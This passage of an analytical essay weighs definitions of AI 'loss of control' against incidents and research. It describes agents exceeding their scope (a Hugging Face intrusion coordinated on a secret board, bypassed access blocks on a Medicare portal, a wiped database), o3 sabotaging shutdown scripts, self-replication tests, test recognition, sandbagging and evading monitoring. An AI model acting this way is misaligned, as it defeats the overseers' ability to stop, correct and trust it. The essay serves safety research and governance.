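The estimates rest on limited data, and other constraints might well prevent an explosion. Researchers need computing power to test ideas, and nobody knows whether their experiments must grow in proportion to the largest models. If they must, the available data suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion. Progress could also stall because training data run short, some tasks are hard to automate, or training a model can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues conclude that the gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed to start an explosion, but are probably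 approaching it.

Recursive self-improvement strengthens the argument for securing control in advance, most obviously because it shortens the time available. Suppose a developer expects to reach its warning threshold a year before any model becomes dangerous, and needs six months to build the safeguards. At today's pace, it finishes with six months to spare. If AI progress is ten times faster but the safeguards still take six months, the year shrinks to about five weeks and the developer finishes almost five months too late. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that AI could speed up safety research too, so the result depends on whether it speeds up safety or capabilities work more.

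Automation also makes problems harder to detect, because people who no longer do the research lose both the opportunity and the expertise to spot them. A misaligned system might "poison" its successors, as Chan and colleagues put it, so that replacing it would not remove the fault.

Recursive self-improvement is not in itself a loss of control. A company could let AI redesign AI but require people to approve each new generation, and stop if they no longer understood what they were approving. The EU code of practice, in the full definition that Barrett and colleagues quote, lists self-improvement as one of several sources from which the risk may emerge, along with deception and self-replication. Loss of control also doesn't require self-improvement, since human researchers could build a system too capable for their own safeguards to control.

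### Whether a fixed level exists

Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control to AI far below the level of superintelligence. They borrow the idea of "requisite variety" from cybernetics, where it means having enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way of a goal. Whether people have enough depends on their own resources as well as on the AI. For example, a model that can't escape from a laboratory that checks every command might easily escape from one that checks none.

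A defender of the threshold reading can accept that the dangerous level of capability depends on the safeguards in place. A town behind a higher levee floods at a higher water level, but it still floods at some level. Similarly, the threshold reading requires only that there be a dangerous level for each set of safeguards. But because safeguards differ between laboratories, a rule that named one level of capability for all of them would be too strict for some and too lax for others.

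Chin and colleagues also argue that control is relative to who holds it. If an agent locks its developer out, the developer has lost control, but a government that can still cut the power to the data centre has not. Anyone who uses the threshold reading must therefore specify whose ability to oversee and reverse they mean.

### Ability without propensity

A system that could escape but never tries does no harm. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* accepts this and says that predictions about capabilities alone are not enough to justify concern. Uuk and colleagues go further and hold that a system that robustly pursues its developers' objectives remains controllable. On the threshold reading, the same system would be out of control if it were capable enough to resist correction.

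One reply is that many different goals would give a system a reason to resist. A machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee cannot do so after someone switches it off, so it has an incentive to prevent the shutdown. Some mathematical models support this reasoning, but the 2025 edition warns against relying on them. Some key models falsely assume that all the ways a system could generalise from its training are equally likely.

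A better reply is that overseers may be unable to tell which systems have the propensity. The 2025 edition compares AI to a dog whose owner scolds it for jumping on the sofa. The dog may learn to stay off the sofa altogether, or only while the owner is at home. Similarly, if an AI system can recognise tests, its good behaviour in them could mean that it behaves well in general or only when tested.

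This is a good reason to worry about capable systems whose propensities nobody can verify, but a weaker reason to say that people have already lost control of them. The objection therefore counts much more against a constitutive threshold than against an enabling one.

### Gradual change

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that loss of control will most likely emerge gradually, as models gain influence over social and economic decisions. A gradual process can still reach a threshold, and the institute's own scale of warning signs ends at a level where corrective measures no longer work. Christiano had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually, but he still warns of an irreversible loss of control.

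Passive loss of control, as the International AI Safety Report calls it, is harder to fit into the threshold reading. In these scenarios, people hand over decisions to AI until they can no longer supervise them, without any system resisting oversight. Suppose AI schedules a country's power stations, and over ten years the engineers who used to do it retire. The software has not improved, yet nobody could now take over from it. The definition of the threshold reading can cover this case, because the system's capabilities now exceed what the remaining staff can oversee. But an evaluator who tested only the software would find no change. Both editions of the report concentrate on active scenarios, in which AI systems themselves undermine control.

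### Whether anyone can know the level in advance

Bengio and colleagues concede that it is hard to say how capable a model must be before the likelihood that it will undermine control justifies mandatory safeguards. Even if governments agreed on a level, capabilities might interact in ways that made it hard to tell when a model had reached it. Experience may not settle the matter either because, as Uuk and colleagues point out, responsible researchers cannot test the most dangerous abilities under realistic conditions. Such a test could mean letting a system spread across the real internet to see whether anyone could regain control of it.

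Proponents answer that uncertainty about where the point of losing control lies is a reason to stop well short of it. In practice this means setting a warning threshold far below any level of capability that could plausibly enable loss of control. Chan and colleagues apply this reasoning to recursive self-improvement and want governments to prepare now, because "the window for action may close" once an intelligence explosion begins.

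The reply justifies caution but doesn't establish how much. If nobody knows where the threshold is, a regulator could defend almost any stopping point, and an early one delays medical and other benefits. Some experts would see no reason to accept that delay, because they think that AI systems will never acquire the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The dispute is hard to resolve because sceptics can cite every year without a disaster as evidence, but such years would also be expected before a disaster if the threshold reading is correct.

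## Degrees of loss of control, and cases on which the readings disagree

Taken literally, the operational reading counts an agent opening a canteen menu as a loss of control, while the threshold reading can limit the term to disasters that have never happened. One way to accommodate both is to treat loss of control as a matter of degree. Apollo Research's *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix et al., November 2025) takes this approach, placing minor failures and human extinction on one scale.

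They began by looking for a definition that officials could use as it stood, but did not find one. Existing definitions disagree about how intelligent an AI must be. Some refer to oversight and others to control, and some allow for recovery while others seem to rule it out. They looked most closely at the EU code of practice and the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, because a wide range of experts had helped shape both.

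Even these two texts differ on how to classify events that have already happened. A coding agent once wiped a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing. This could count as loss of control under the EU code, which refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct" a model, but not under the report's definition, because people regained control easily. Stix and colleagues feared that such vagueness would lead officials to raise false alarms over small failures and miss early signs of large ones.

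### Two measures and one price

The Playbook grades events by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the AI from doing more damage and to halt the harm it has already set off. If an AI released a virus and engineers deleted the AI an hour later, they would have regained control of the AI quickly, but the event would still be persistent because the virus would keep spreading.

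Stix and colleagues do not measure the two separately. They estimate the economic damage of an event and use the same figure for both, on the grounds that disasters cost more when they hurt more people and when they last longer. They then convert the damage into a score on a logarithmic scale:

score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

Damage of $1 scores 0, and damage of $550 trillion, which is about their estimate of the damage from human extinction, scores 100. Each tenfold increase in damage adds about 7 points.

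The scale has three degrees:

- A *deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. The wiped database is an example. Another is a purchase by OpenAI's agent Operator, whose user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.
- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage and is difficult to contain, but people can do it, perhaps at great cost.
- *Strict loss of control* is as severe as possible and permanent, as in the case of human extinction.

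Stix and colleagues draw the line between a deviation and bounded loss of control at $1.4 billion of damage, or a score of 62. The dollar figure comes from the Strategic National Risk Assessment, a 2011 exercise in which the US government decided how much damage makes a hazard a national-level event. The threshold was $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, and $1 billion for cyberattacks on data. Stix and colleagues used the highest threshold, adjusted for inflation.

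Because of that choice, the Playbook would call it a deviation if an AI agent shut down part of a power network and caused $500 million of damage. This is odd, because the assessment from which the Playbook took its threshold would call the same act by a hacker a national-level event.

Stix and colleagues also hold that deviations, the lowest degree on their scale of loss of control, are not really losses of control. Most events that the operational reading would count as losses of control are deviations, so the Playbook does not treat them even as mild cases.

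### Twelve scenarios

To find out what researchers mean by loss of control, Stix and colleagues searched 130 works for passages that explain in detail how an AI could cause some outcome. They kept those that fitted at least one of four definitions: the two above, one in a US Senate bill and one in the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by international experts. This left 40 scenarios, of which only 12 were specific enough for them to estimate the damage.

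| Scenario | Estimated damage | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion each | Strict |
| An AI releases a virus about as deadly as the Black Death | $120 trillion | Bounded |
| People shut down an AI-run economy and suffer decades of hardship | $16.7 trillion | Bounded |
| An AI helps terrorists release biological weapons | $14.4 trillion | Bounded |
| A security AI locks administrators out of vital systems | $13.3 trillion | Bounded |
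| Military AI sets off a conflict between the US and China | $5.5 trillion | Bounded |
| AI systems impose blackouts across the US and the EU | $2.26 trillion | Bounded |
| An email assistant makes people anxious and distrustful | $6.32 billion a year | Bounded |
| An AI copies itself and steals from financial systems | $3 billion | Bounded |

The estimates are rough. For the blackouts, Stix and colleagues assumed that 5% to 15% of electricity demand would go unmet for three months, and that each missing megawatt-hour would cost $10,000 to $15,000. This gives a range of $0.82 trillion to $3.69 trillion, and the table shows the midpoint. For the email assistant, they assumed that an additional 1% of American adults would develop an anxiety disorder, and multiplied those 2.74 million people by an average medical cost of $2,305 per person per year.

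None of the 12 scenarios falls below $1.4 billion. Stix and colleagues infer that "loss of control" refers only to events above that amount, and therefore that no loss of control had occurred by the time they wrote.

The inference is weak. The works were chosen because they discuss the implications of future AI progress, and writers on that subject are unlikely to describe an unwanted purchase in detail. Half the scenarios come from two publications, and nobody knows where the 28 scenarios without a cost estimate would fall. Most of the 130 works do not contain the phrase "loss of control", so they are poor evidence of how people use it.

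Using one price for both measures causes a deeper problem, because an event can then never score high on one and low on the other. The email assistant does severe damage over several years because nobody notices the pattern, but once somebody did, its makers could presumably change or withdraw it easily. The opposite case would be a program that copies itself onto millions of computers and does almost nothing there. Its economic damage might be tiny, so the Playbook would score it low on persistence even if nobody could ever remove it.

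Stix and colleagues say that the two measures may not be equivalent in every case, and list events where they give different results as a subject for further research. Uuk and colleagues summarise bounded loss of control as an event of high severity and low persistence, whereas under the Playbook's definition it must be difficult to contain.

### Preparing without a known threshold

The Playbook's advice doesn't depend on the scale. Researchers disagree about which capabilities could lead to a loss of control, and at what level, so Stix and colleagues recommend working on an AI system's surroundings, namely its deployment context (where people use it and for what), its affordances and its permissions.

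The same army might use one AI to transcribe old documents and another to select targets, and only the second use is high-stakes. Stix and colleagues count critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research as high-stakes. They would reject some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

Their worked example is an AI that manages someone's email. The person deploying it should ask whether a leak from the inbox could endanger anyone and which other systems the AI connects to, then remove any affordance or permission it can do without. Internet access is an obvious candidate, since the user can supply the information the AI needs to answer messages. The deployer should repeat the exercise regularly and whenever the risks change. The advice is sensible on either reading, because an agent with less access has fewer ways to leave its authorised scope and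 fewer means of resisting its overseers.

Stix and colleagues expect such restraint to weaken over time, because companies and governments gain from giving capable systems more access. Society would then enter what they call a state of vulnerability, in which an AI has, or could get, everything it needs to cause a loss of control, and only a malfunction is missing. That malfunction could be misalignment or a "pure malfunction", a fault unrelated to the system's goals.

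Nobody can prove that a system will never malfunction, so they think society would probably face a loss of control sooner or later. At best, society could keep postponing it with tests before deployment, constant monitoring, limits on what the AI can affect, and emergency plans that are easy to put into action.

This argument's step from "possible" to "probable in the end" is too quick. Most malfunctions would not set off anything. The Playbook's own example is a pair of older language models that explained the word "distribute" when users asked about a certain rare string of characters. A risk that never reaches zero also need not add up to near-certainty. A 1% chance of disaster every year would add up to about 63% over a century, but if the chance started at 1% and halved each year, the total would stay below 2% forever. The outcome therefore depends on how fast safeguards improve relative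 to the danger, and the safeguards do not have to be perfect.

### Accidents and adversaries

Emergency planners also need to know why control has failed. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, published in May 2026, divides cases where recovery is possible but extremely costly into adversarial and accidental ones. In an adversarial case, an AI intentionally tries to undermine human control. Accidental cases result from how people have arranged things, such as a society becoming too dependent on AI or many agents interacting faster than anyone can supervise.

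The framework recommends circuit breakers for accidents. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down automatically when readings leave the safe range. An automatic mechanism could likewise disconnect AI systems that were pushing each other outside safe limits. People could then find the fault and switch the systems back on. Governments could install such mechanisms now with little political difficulty.

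An adversary would adapt to whatever people did, so the framework recommends escalation. Officials would start by isolating particular systems, then cut networks and computing power, and as a last resort shut down the electricity supply. They would keep each measure in place until they had checked that it had worked. The framework requires officials to neutralise the threat, not just contain it, before they lift the restrictions, because a hidden copy of the AI could start up again once the networks came back.

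It grades the response by how much infrastructure people would have to interrupt:

- Class 0 measures go no further than a single data centre.
- Class 1 measures include shutting down networks or groups of data centres.
- Class 2 measures shut down critical infrastructure on a wide scale and could themselves harm billions of people, by disrupting supplies of food, water and medicine.

Mistaking one kind of case for the other could be very harmful. Suppose the trading agents of several banks push prices down in a loop, and the exchange stops them for 15 minutes. If the cause was an accident, a restart with new limits may solve the problem. If one agent caused the crash deliberately and hid a copy of itself, the restart gives it a chance to do it again. But if the government treated every such crash as an attack and cut off the power, it could easily do more damage than the crash. Responders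 may not know at first which kind of case they face, and the framework does not cover detection and verification. It does suggest that systems should restart in a restricted "safe mode" and stay in it until people have finished checking them.

The framework adopts the narrow definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, but its diagrams also include two milder cases. One is "sub-LOC", a condition from which there is a straightforward way to regain control. The other is a "nuisance rogue", which may resist shutdown but is weak enough to contain without much difficulty. Emergency planners have to deal with small incidents too, even those the definition excludes.

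An older division separates active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine control, from passive loss of control, in which people delegate too much to them. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* divides active cases further by whether somebody designed or instructed the AI to behave that way.

Adversarial cases are always active, but an active case need not be adversarial. An agent might disable a monitoring program because it was slowing down the agent's work. This undermines control, so the case is active. Whether it is also adversarial depends on how much intention the word requires, and observers may have no reliable way to tell what an agent intended.

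### Five cases under both readings

The table applies the two readings and the Playbook's scale to two real incidents and three hypothetical situations.

| Case | Operational reading | Threshold reading | Playbook degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Yes | Probably not | Deviation, unless the damage reached $1.4 billion |
| An OpenAI agent opens non-public files on a Medicare portal | Yes | No | Deviation |
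| A highly capable model stays isolated and has done nothing wrong | No, if staff can supervise and stop it | Yes, if it could defeat its isolation | None |
| A society depends on AI and cannot switch it off | Yes | Only if the AI's capabilities are the obstacle | None until there is damage |
| An operator knowingly lets an agent run without limits | Only if nobody can effectively intervene | No, for an ordinary agent | None until there is damage |

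#### Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A highly capable research model that OpenAI had never released was mainly responsible, and all the models were running with reduced safeguards.

The agents clearly left their authorised scope, and oversight had been failing for some time. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that the behaviour behind the attack had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) recounts that OpenAI learned it was responsible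 only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated, focusing on how the agents had worked together through a secret message board. METR counted about 1,200 agents on the board, of which about 700 joined the attack. But according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, so most of what is known about the earlier warning signs comes from OpenAI.

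It's doubtful that the attack was adversarial. An earlier article in Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's technical report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI likewise said that its models had no malicious intent and were trying to solve the evaluation. But the agents undermined human control along the way, so the case was active.

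On the threshold reading, loss of control depends on whether the agents could have prevented people from noticing or stopping them. They went unnoticed for days, but perhaps only because nobody was looking in the right place. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the safeguards on the company's released products would have detected the activity as unsafe. If so, people could have overseen these agents, and OpenAI failed to do so. The table has "probably not" instead of "no" because the claim is OpenAI's judgement of its own safeguards, made after the event.

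The Playbook's scale fits this case poorly. Unless the damage reached $1.4 billion, the attack counts as a deviation, the same category as an unwanted purchase. But the Playbook describes deviations as simple to stop at little or no cost, and this attack involved hundreds of agents and more than one company. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that some deviations may be early warnings of something worse, but leave identifying them to future research.

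#### The Medicare portal

The agent that opened non-public files on the Australian portal in June left its authorised scope by getting round the access blocks. That is enough to count as a loss of control on the operational reading. OpenAI's long delay in telling the Australian government was a failure of notification, but it doesn't show when OpenAI's staff first noticed or whether they could have stopped the agent in time. The known facts don't suggest that the agent was impossible to stop.

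On either reading, this incident gets the same classification as the attack on Hugging Face, though that attack was much larger and better coordinated. A scale of degrees should distinguish the two, but under the Playbook's economic threshold both probably fall in the lowest category.

#### The isolated model

Suppose a laboratory keeps a highly capable model on computers with no outside connection. Staff read its answers, and it has always shut down when told to. On the operational reading, the staff control the model if their supervision works and they could actually stop it. Good behaviour alone does not prove this, because the model might only appear compliant, as in one of the STPA scenarios described by Barrett and colleagues.

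Under the threshold reading, whether the laboratory still has control depends on whether the isolation would hold if the model tried to defeat it. A model that could persuade an employee to connect it to the internet is already out of control, even if it never tries. Two people who accept this reading could therefore disagree about the same model because they disagree about how secure the technical barriers are or how easily the staff could be persuaded.

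The Playbook assigns this model no degree of loss of control, because there has been no event and no damage. But if the model could obtain the access it needed by itself, the situation would meet the description of a state of vulnerability, which is very close to what counts as loss of control on the threshold reading. Stix and colleagues regard this state as a precondition for loss of control, so they disagree with the threshold reading partly about which stage to call "loss of control".

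#### The dependent society

In a hypothetical country, AI runs the food supply, the banks and the hospitals. It does only what people have authorised, so it has not departed from its scope, but switching it off would cause a famine. On the operational reading, people have still lost control if they cannot effectively intervene. The case is less clear if they can correct the AI while it runs. Most countries could not switch off their electricity supply without disaster either, but their engineers can repair a power station or change its output, so these countries have given up only one of the four parts of control.

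On the threshold reading, it matters why the AI cannot be switched off. If it is so much more capable than people that nobody could understand or replace its work, its capabilities exceed what people can oversee or reverse. But quite a simple program could be just as indispensable, for lack of an alternative, if the country had destroyed its paper records and dismissed everyone who knew the old system.

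*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* calls the gradual version of this case "slow capture" and classifies it as accidental. Chin and colleagues add that people can lose control at one level and keep it at another. For example, the country's citizens may have no say in how AI distributes food but still be able to eat what they like.

The Playbook leaves out human disempowerment because its effects are too uncertain, but it includes a scenario in which humanity must decide how to shut down an AI-run economy. It puts the cost of the resulting hardship at $16.7 trillion, nearly all of which arises only once people begin the shutdown. While people still depend on the AI and it works well, the economy may be thriving, so the scale would register a loss of control when people took control back.

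#### The operator without limits

If an operator gives an agent a bank account, tells it to make money by any means and goes on holiday, the agent can hardly exceed its authorised scope, because the operator has authorised everything. Under the operational reading, operators who recklessly grant such broad authority therefore seem less likely to count as having lost control.

It can avoid this result in two ways. First, an operator can authorise only what is theirs to permit, so the agent would exceed its authorised scope if it entered another company's network, whatever its instructions said. Second, the operator may have lost the ability to intervene. An operator who can check the agent by phone and stop it within seconds still has control and is choosing not to use it, but if nobody could stop the agent before it did serious harm, oversight failed when the operator left.

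On the threshold reading, people have lost control of an agent if it is capable enough to resist them, even if its operator is careful. An ordinary agent that runs unsupervised for a month doesn't meet that threshold, because the operator's carelessness doesn't change what the agent can do, and people could still oversee it if they chose to.

If the agent caused $2 billion of damage, the event would be above the Playbook's threshold for bounded loss of control. But Stix and colleagues also treat a malfunction as a necessary condition for loss of control, and an agent that faithfully follows a reckless instruction may not have malfunctioned. The operator might then be responsible for a disaster that was large enough to qualify but was not a loss of control. If the operator had wanted the harm, it would be misuse.

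### Harm that has not happened

The Playbook's scale is most useful after an event has happened. A minister can use it to justify not treating a mistaken purchase as a national emergency, and researchers can use it to say they are worried about bounded loss of control without implying that everyone will die. It also shows that an event can be catastrophic while falling far short of threatening extinction.

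The scale is much less useful while a danger is still developing. Suppose an AI secretly takes over a bank's payment system on Monday and steals $2 billion on Friday. On Wednesday the managers have already lost control of the system, but there is no damage yet, and the formula cannot score zero damage. If an engineer happened to remove the AI on Thursday, the scale would not record the near miss. Stix and colleagues recognise this difficulty when they call loss of control a "creeping problem", meaning that it may be hard to say when control was lost. Chin and colleagues object that the Playbook never defines control. Without that definition, the scale can grade the harm but cannot measure how much control the managers still have on Wednesday.

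One possible fix is to grade systems by expected damage. A model with a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage would then count as $5 billion, well above the Playbook's threshold, even if it had never done anything wrong. But someone would have to estimate that probability, which depends on what the model can do, what it tends to do and how well its safeguards work. Stix and colleagues decline to estimate how likely any of their scenarios is. People who disagree about whether an untested capability amounts to a loss of control would probably disagree about that estimate too.

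## How each reading changes a risk assessment

The estimated probability of a loss of control depends on what the assessor counts as one. Suppose two assessors examine the same AI agent, which handles 200,000 office tasks a month. The figures in this example are invented.

The first assessor uses the operational reading and counts how often the agent leaves its authorised scope and how often nobody puts things right.

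| Step | Rate | Cases left per month |
|---|---|---|
| The agent leaves its authorised scope | 1 task in 10,000 | 20 |
| Monitoring fails to stop it | 10% of those | 2 |
| Staff fail to reverse the effects within a day | 5% of those | 0.1 |

The result of 0.1 a month means that staff fail to reverse about one departure every ten months. It does not measure how serious each one is, which might be anything from an unwanted calendar invitation to a leak of medical records.

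The other assessor uses the threshold reading and gives the agent a set of autonomy tests, such as whether it can obtain its own computing power. The company's rules require new safeguards once a system passes 50% of the tests. The agent passes 40%, so this assessor records no risk and does not report the 20 monthly departures.

The results could be reversed for a different system. Suppose a laboratory keeps a model on computers with no outside connection, and the model passes 70% of the same tests but has never left its authorised scope. On the threshold reading, the laboratory must add safeguards or halt, but on the operational reading there is nothing to record as long as staff can supervise the model and stop it.

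A clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. If an event has not happened in *n* independent attempts, the "rule of three" puts an upper limit of about 3/*n* on its true rate, with 95% confidence. If the isolated model has completed 30,000 tasks without a departure, its true rate of departures could still be as high as 1 in 10,000, the same as the office agent's. Because it is isolated, it has also had few opportunities to leave its scope.

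### When the rates depend on each other

Multiplying the office agent's rates gives the right answer only if each rate describes the cases that actually reach that step:

unreversed departures = tasks × P(departs) × P(not stopped | departs) × P(not reversed | departs and is not stopped)

The vertical bar means "given that", so the company needs to know how often its monitoring stops an agent that has left its scope. Real departures are rare, so it may have measured something easier, such as how often the monitoring catches obvious violations planted in the agent's work.

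Suppose an agent that leaves its scope also tends to avoid monitoring, so monitoring stops only 20% of the departures and staff reverse only 50% of the rest within a day. Of the 20 departures, 16 get past the monitoring and 8 are still not reversed after a day. The risk is eighty times higher, although the agent leaves its scope no more often than before.

A few evasive departures are enough to change the total a lot. If 19 of the 20 are accidents and one is evasive, the accidents contribute about 0.1 unreversed departures a month and the evasive one contributes 0.4, so the total is about five times the original estimate.

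The company might even think things had improved. Its monitoring stopped 18 departures a month in the original case, but would stop only 4 if all the departures became evasive. Managers who counted only the departures that monitoring caught would see incidents fall by more than three-quarters.

This supports one part of the threshold reading. How well oversight works depends partly on what the system can do, so a company can't assume that monitoring will catch a new model as often as it caught the old one. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than they expected, in the frontier models they test.

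But the calculation doesn't show that control becomes irrecoverable at some level of capability. Within a day, staff still reverse half of the departures that get past the monitoring, and they might reverse the others within a week. The calculation also doesn't show that any real agent tends to avoid monitoring this often.

The calculation also doesn't justify the 50% limit. The office agent still passes only 40% of the autonomy tests, so the threshold assessor records no risk. If only a tenth of the tests concern avoiding detection, the agent could pass all of them and stay below the limit.

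### Records, audits and drills

An assessor who uses the operational reading relies on what has happened in use. Incident records are the most direct evidence, but serious incidents are rare. Near misses, such as a blocked attempt to open a payroll file, are usually more common, so they can reveal a change sooner.

Audits find departures that monitoring missed. If auditors checked a random tenth of the office agent's tasks, they would find 2 of the 20 monthly departures on average, but in about one month in eight they would find none by chance. One clean audit is therefore poor evidence that an agent never leaves its scope.

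In a shutdown drill, staff order a system to stop and measure how long it takes. Nobody has yet established what would make a drill convincing. In September 2026, Britain's Alan Turing Institute described the AI "kill switch" as a metaphor that engineers have yet to turn into a proven solution, according to Qazinform's *Turing Institute urges action on frontier AI risks*. The institute wants scientists to find out whether people can safely shut down systems already in use, and what evidence would show this.

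Drills can also provide evidence for one kind of threshold. NDTV's *Humans Could Lose Control Of 'Superintelligent AI' Within 5 Years* quotes the Turing Institute as placing a "critical threshold" at the point where people can keep meaningful authority only by accepting slower decisions or lower measured performance. No test of the AI alone could locate that point. A hospital could look for it by having doctors schedule the operating theatres without AI for a day and measuring how much longer patients waited.

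Experts disagree about what incidents reveal. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Wiblin, 2026), a summary of Christiano's lectures describes the Hugging Face attack as following almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover. According to the summary, the main missing elements were a view of humans as obstacles to overcome and the ambition to take over completely.

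Waseem Ahmed, an engineer, took a calmer view of the incident in AISI's own testing, in which an agent invented identities to deceive real people. He told SecurityBrief UK that the deception was a by-product of pursuing a difficult goal and not a loss of control in the popular sense. His explanation is plausible but only partly reassuring, because the agent deceived people even if it was only trying to finish a task.

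More seriously, the worst incidents might leave no usable record. Uuk and colleagues recommend incident reporting but call it insufficient for the most severe scenarios, where people might be unable to detect an incident, trace its cause or recover from it.

### Tests of self-replication

An assessor who uses the threshold reading needs evidence about abilities that a system may never have used, such as self-replication. A model that can set up working copies of itself on other people's computers is hard to contain, because its overseers have to find and disable every copy.

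AISI uses a set of tests called RepliBench to measure the abilities this would require. *RepliBench*, the paper that introduced the tests, divides replication into obtaining resources, copying the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) out of its developer's systems, setting up a copy on new computers, and keeping the copy running. The tests consist of 86 tasks in 20 groups. In the first round, five frontier models could rent computers from cloud providers and copy weights past simple security, but they struggled to pass identity checks or to set up copies that would last.

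Models have improved quickly. The AI Security Institute reports that on 11 of the 20 task groups, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. Each model usually attempted each task ten times.

These tasks were simplified and run in controlled settings, often with simulated versions of services such as payment processors. The models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing copies of themselves and keeping access to the computers those copies ran on. An average can hide this difference, because a model that passed 95% of the early tasks and 25% of the later ones would also average 60% but would usually fail to replicate.

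A low score on the component tasks of replication is easier to interpret than a high one. A model that cannot do them all probably cannot replicate, but the AI Security Institute (AISI) does not claim that a model that can do them all could also combine them. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not show that a model would try to replicate. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AISI had "not yet" seen evidence of models spontaneously attempting to do so.

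In May 2026, Air, Volkov and colleagues tested the whole process in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They instructed agents to break into a test server, copy a model onto it and start the copy. They counted a run as a success if the copy answered requests, and left out runs in which the agent refused. The last column below includes those runs.

| Model | Release | Successful runs | Success rate without refusals | Success rate with refusals |
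|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 43 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 40 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 50 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 127 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 82 | 33% | 15% |

It makes sense to exclude refusals when measuring what a model can do, but to count them when measuring what it tends to do. GPT-5.4 refused in more than half of its runs, so its success rate in the same experiment is 33% if refusals are excluded and 15% if they are counted.

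In the experiment, Claude and GPT copied the weights of a smaller, publicly available model because they had no access to their own. Each server had one easy weakness and no further defences. The experiment therefore does not show that Claude or GPT can escape. Some publicly available models did copy their own weights, the best of them in 33% of runs without refusals. In a separate demonstration, that model spread without human help from one machine to three others, across three continents, in under three hours. The researchers had made each target vulnerable in advance.

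Propensity tests give a model an opportunity to misbehave without telling it to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test in which an agent has the ordinary job of balancing work between servers while an automatic process keeps shutting services down. The researchers then look for signs that the agent copies itself to keep going.

Air and colleagues cite earlier research in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate themselves under operational pressure. This is compatible with AISI's finding if "spontaneously" means without such pressure. But customers also put agents under pressure, so the distinction may not reassure an operator much.

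Small changes in a test can alter how often a model resists shutdown, so an assessor cannot treat that propensity as one fixed number. The Institute for Security and Technology recounts an experiment by Palisade Research, the organisation behind the replication study, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 trials. When the researchers made it clearer that shutdown took priority, some models sabotaged the script less often, but not all of them stopped.

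Uuk and colleagues judged each study in their review by whether it measured the intended property, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment. No study scored highly on the third criterion. They rated the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative", their lowest rating, because the two studies they assessed had conflicting results. Their review predates most of the models in the table above. The replication experiment tests the complete process better than RepliBench does, but success against undefended servers is still little evidence of how models would perform against defended ones.

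### Models that recognise tests

Any test becomes less reliable if the model can tell it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research tested several models for covert misbehaviour. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the models' written reasoning often showed that they knew they were being evaluated. The researchers also found evidence that this awareness made the models behave covertly less often.

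An invented example shows how much this could distort a result. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 5% of tasks in normal use, but in only 1% when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, testers will measure a rate of 1.8%, about a third of the true rate in use. If the next version recognises every test, they will measure 1%, and the agent will seem safer even though its behaviour with customers hasn't changed.

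Capability tests have a related problem, sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. The AI Security Institute has confirmed that models can do this when told to. It used an automated monitor to check more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests for signs that models also do it without being told to. It found no case in which a model's written reasoning revealed an intention to underperform, but in a few cases models noticed the evaluation and acted differently.

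That is moderately good evidence against widespread sandbagging by 2025 models, but weaker evidence about a model that sandbags without writing down its reasons. AISI also found that its detection methods became less accurate when a larger model performed a more complex task with tools, partly because an honest mistake can look like a deliberate one.

Uuk and colleagues' low rating for situational awareness was more sensitive to the scoring method than their other ratings. Stricter scoring would lower it from weakly to highly implausible, and more generous scoring could raise it to weakly plausible. They recommend watching for deceptive behaviour, the sort of evidence OpenAI and Apollo collected, rather than asking models about themselves.

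Test awareness makes low scores harder to trust than high ones. The office agent's 40% might underestimate its true ability, which might be above the limit. Sandbagging lowers scores, so it cannot explain the isolated model's 70%, although that score might still be too high, for instance because the model had seen similar tasks in training.

Records of real use avoid much of this problem, which is a considerable advantage of the operational reading. They don't avoid it completely, because drills are also tests, and so are the violations a company plants to measure how well its monitoring works.

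### Indications and warning

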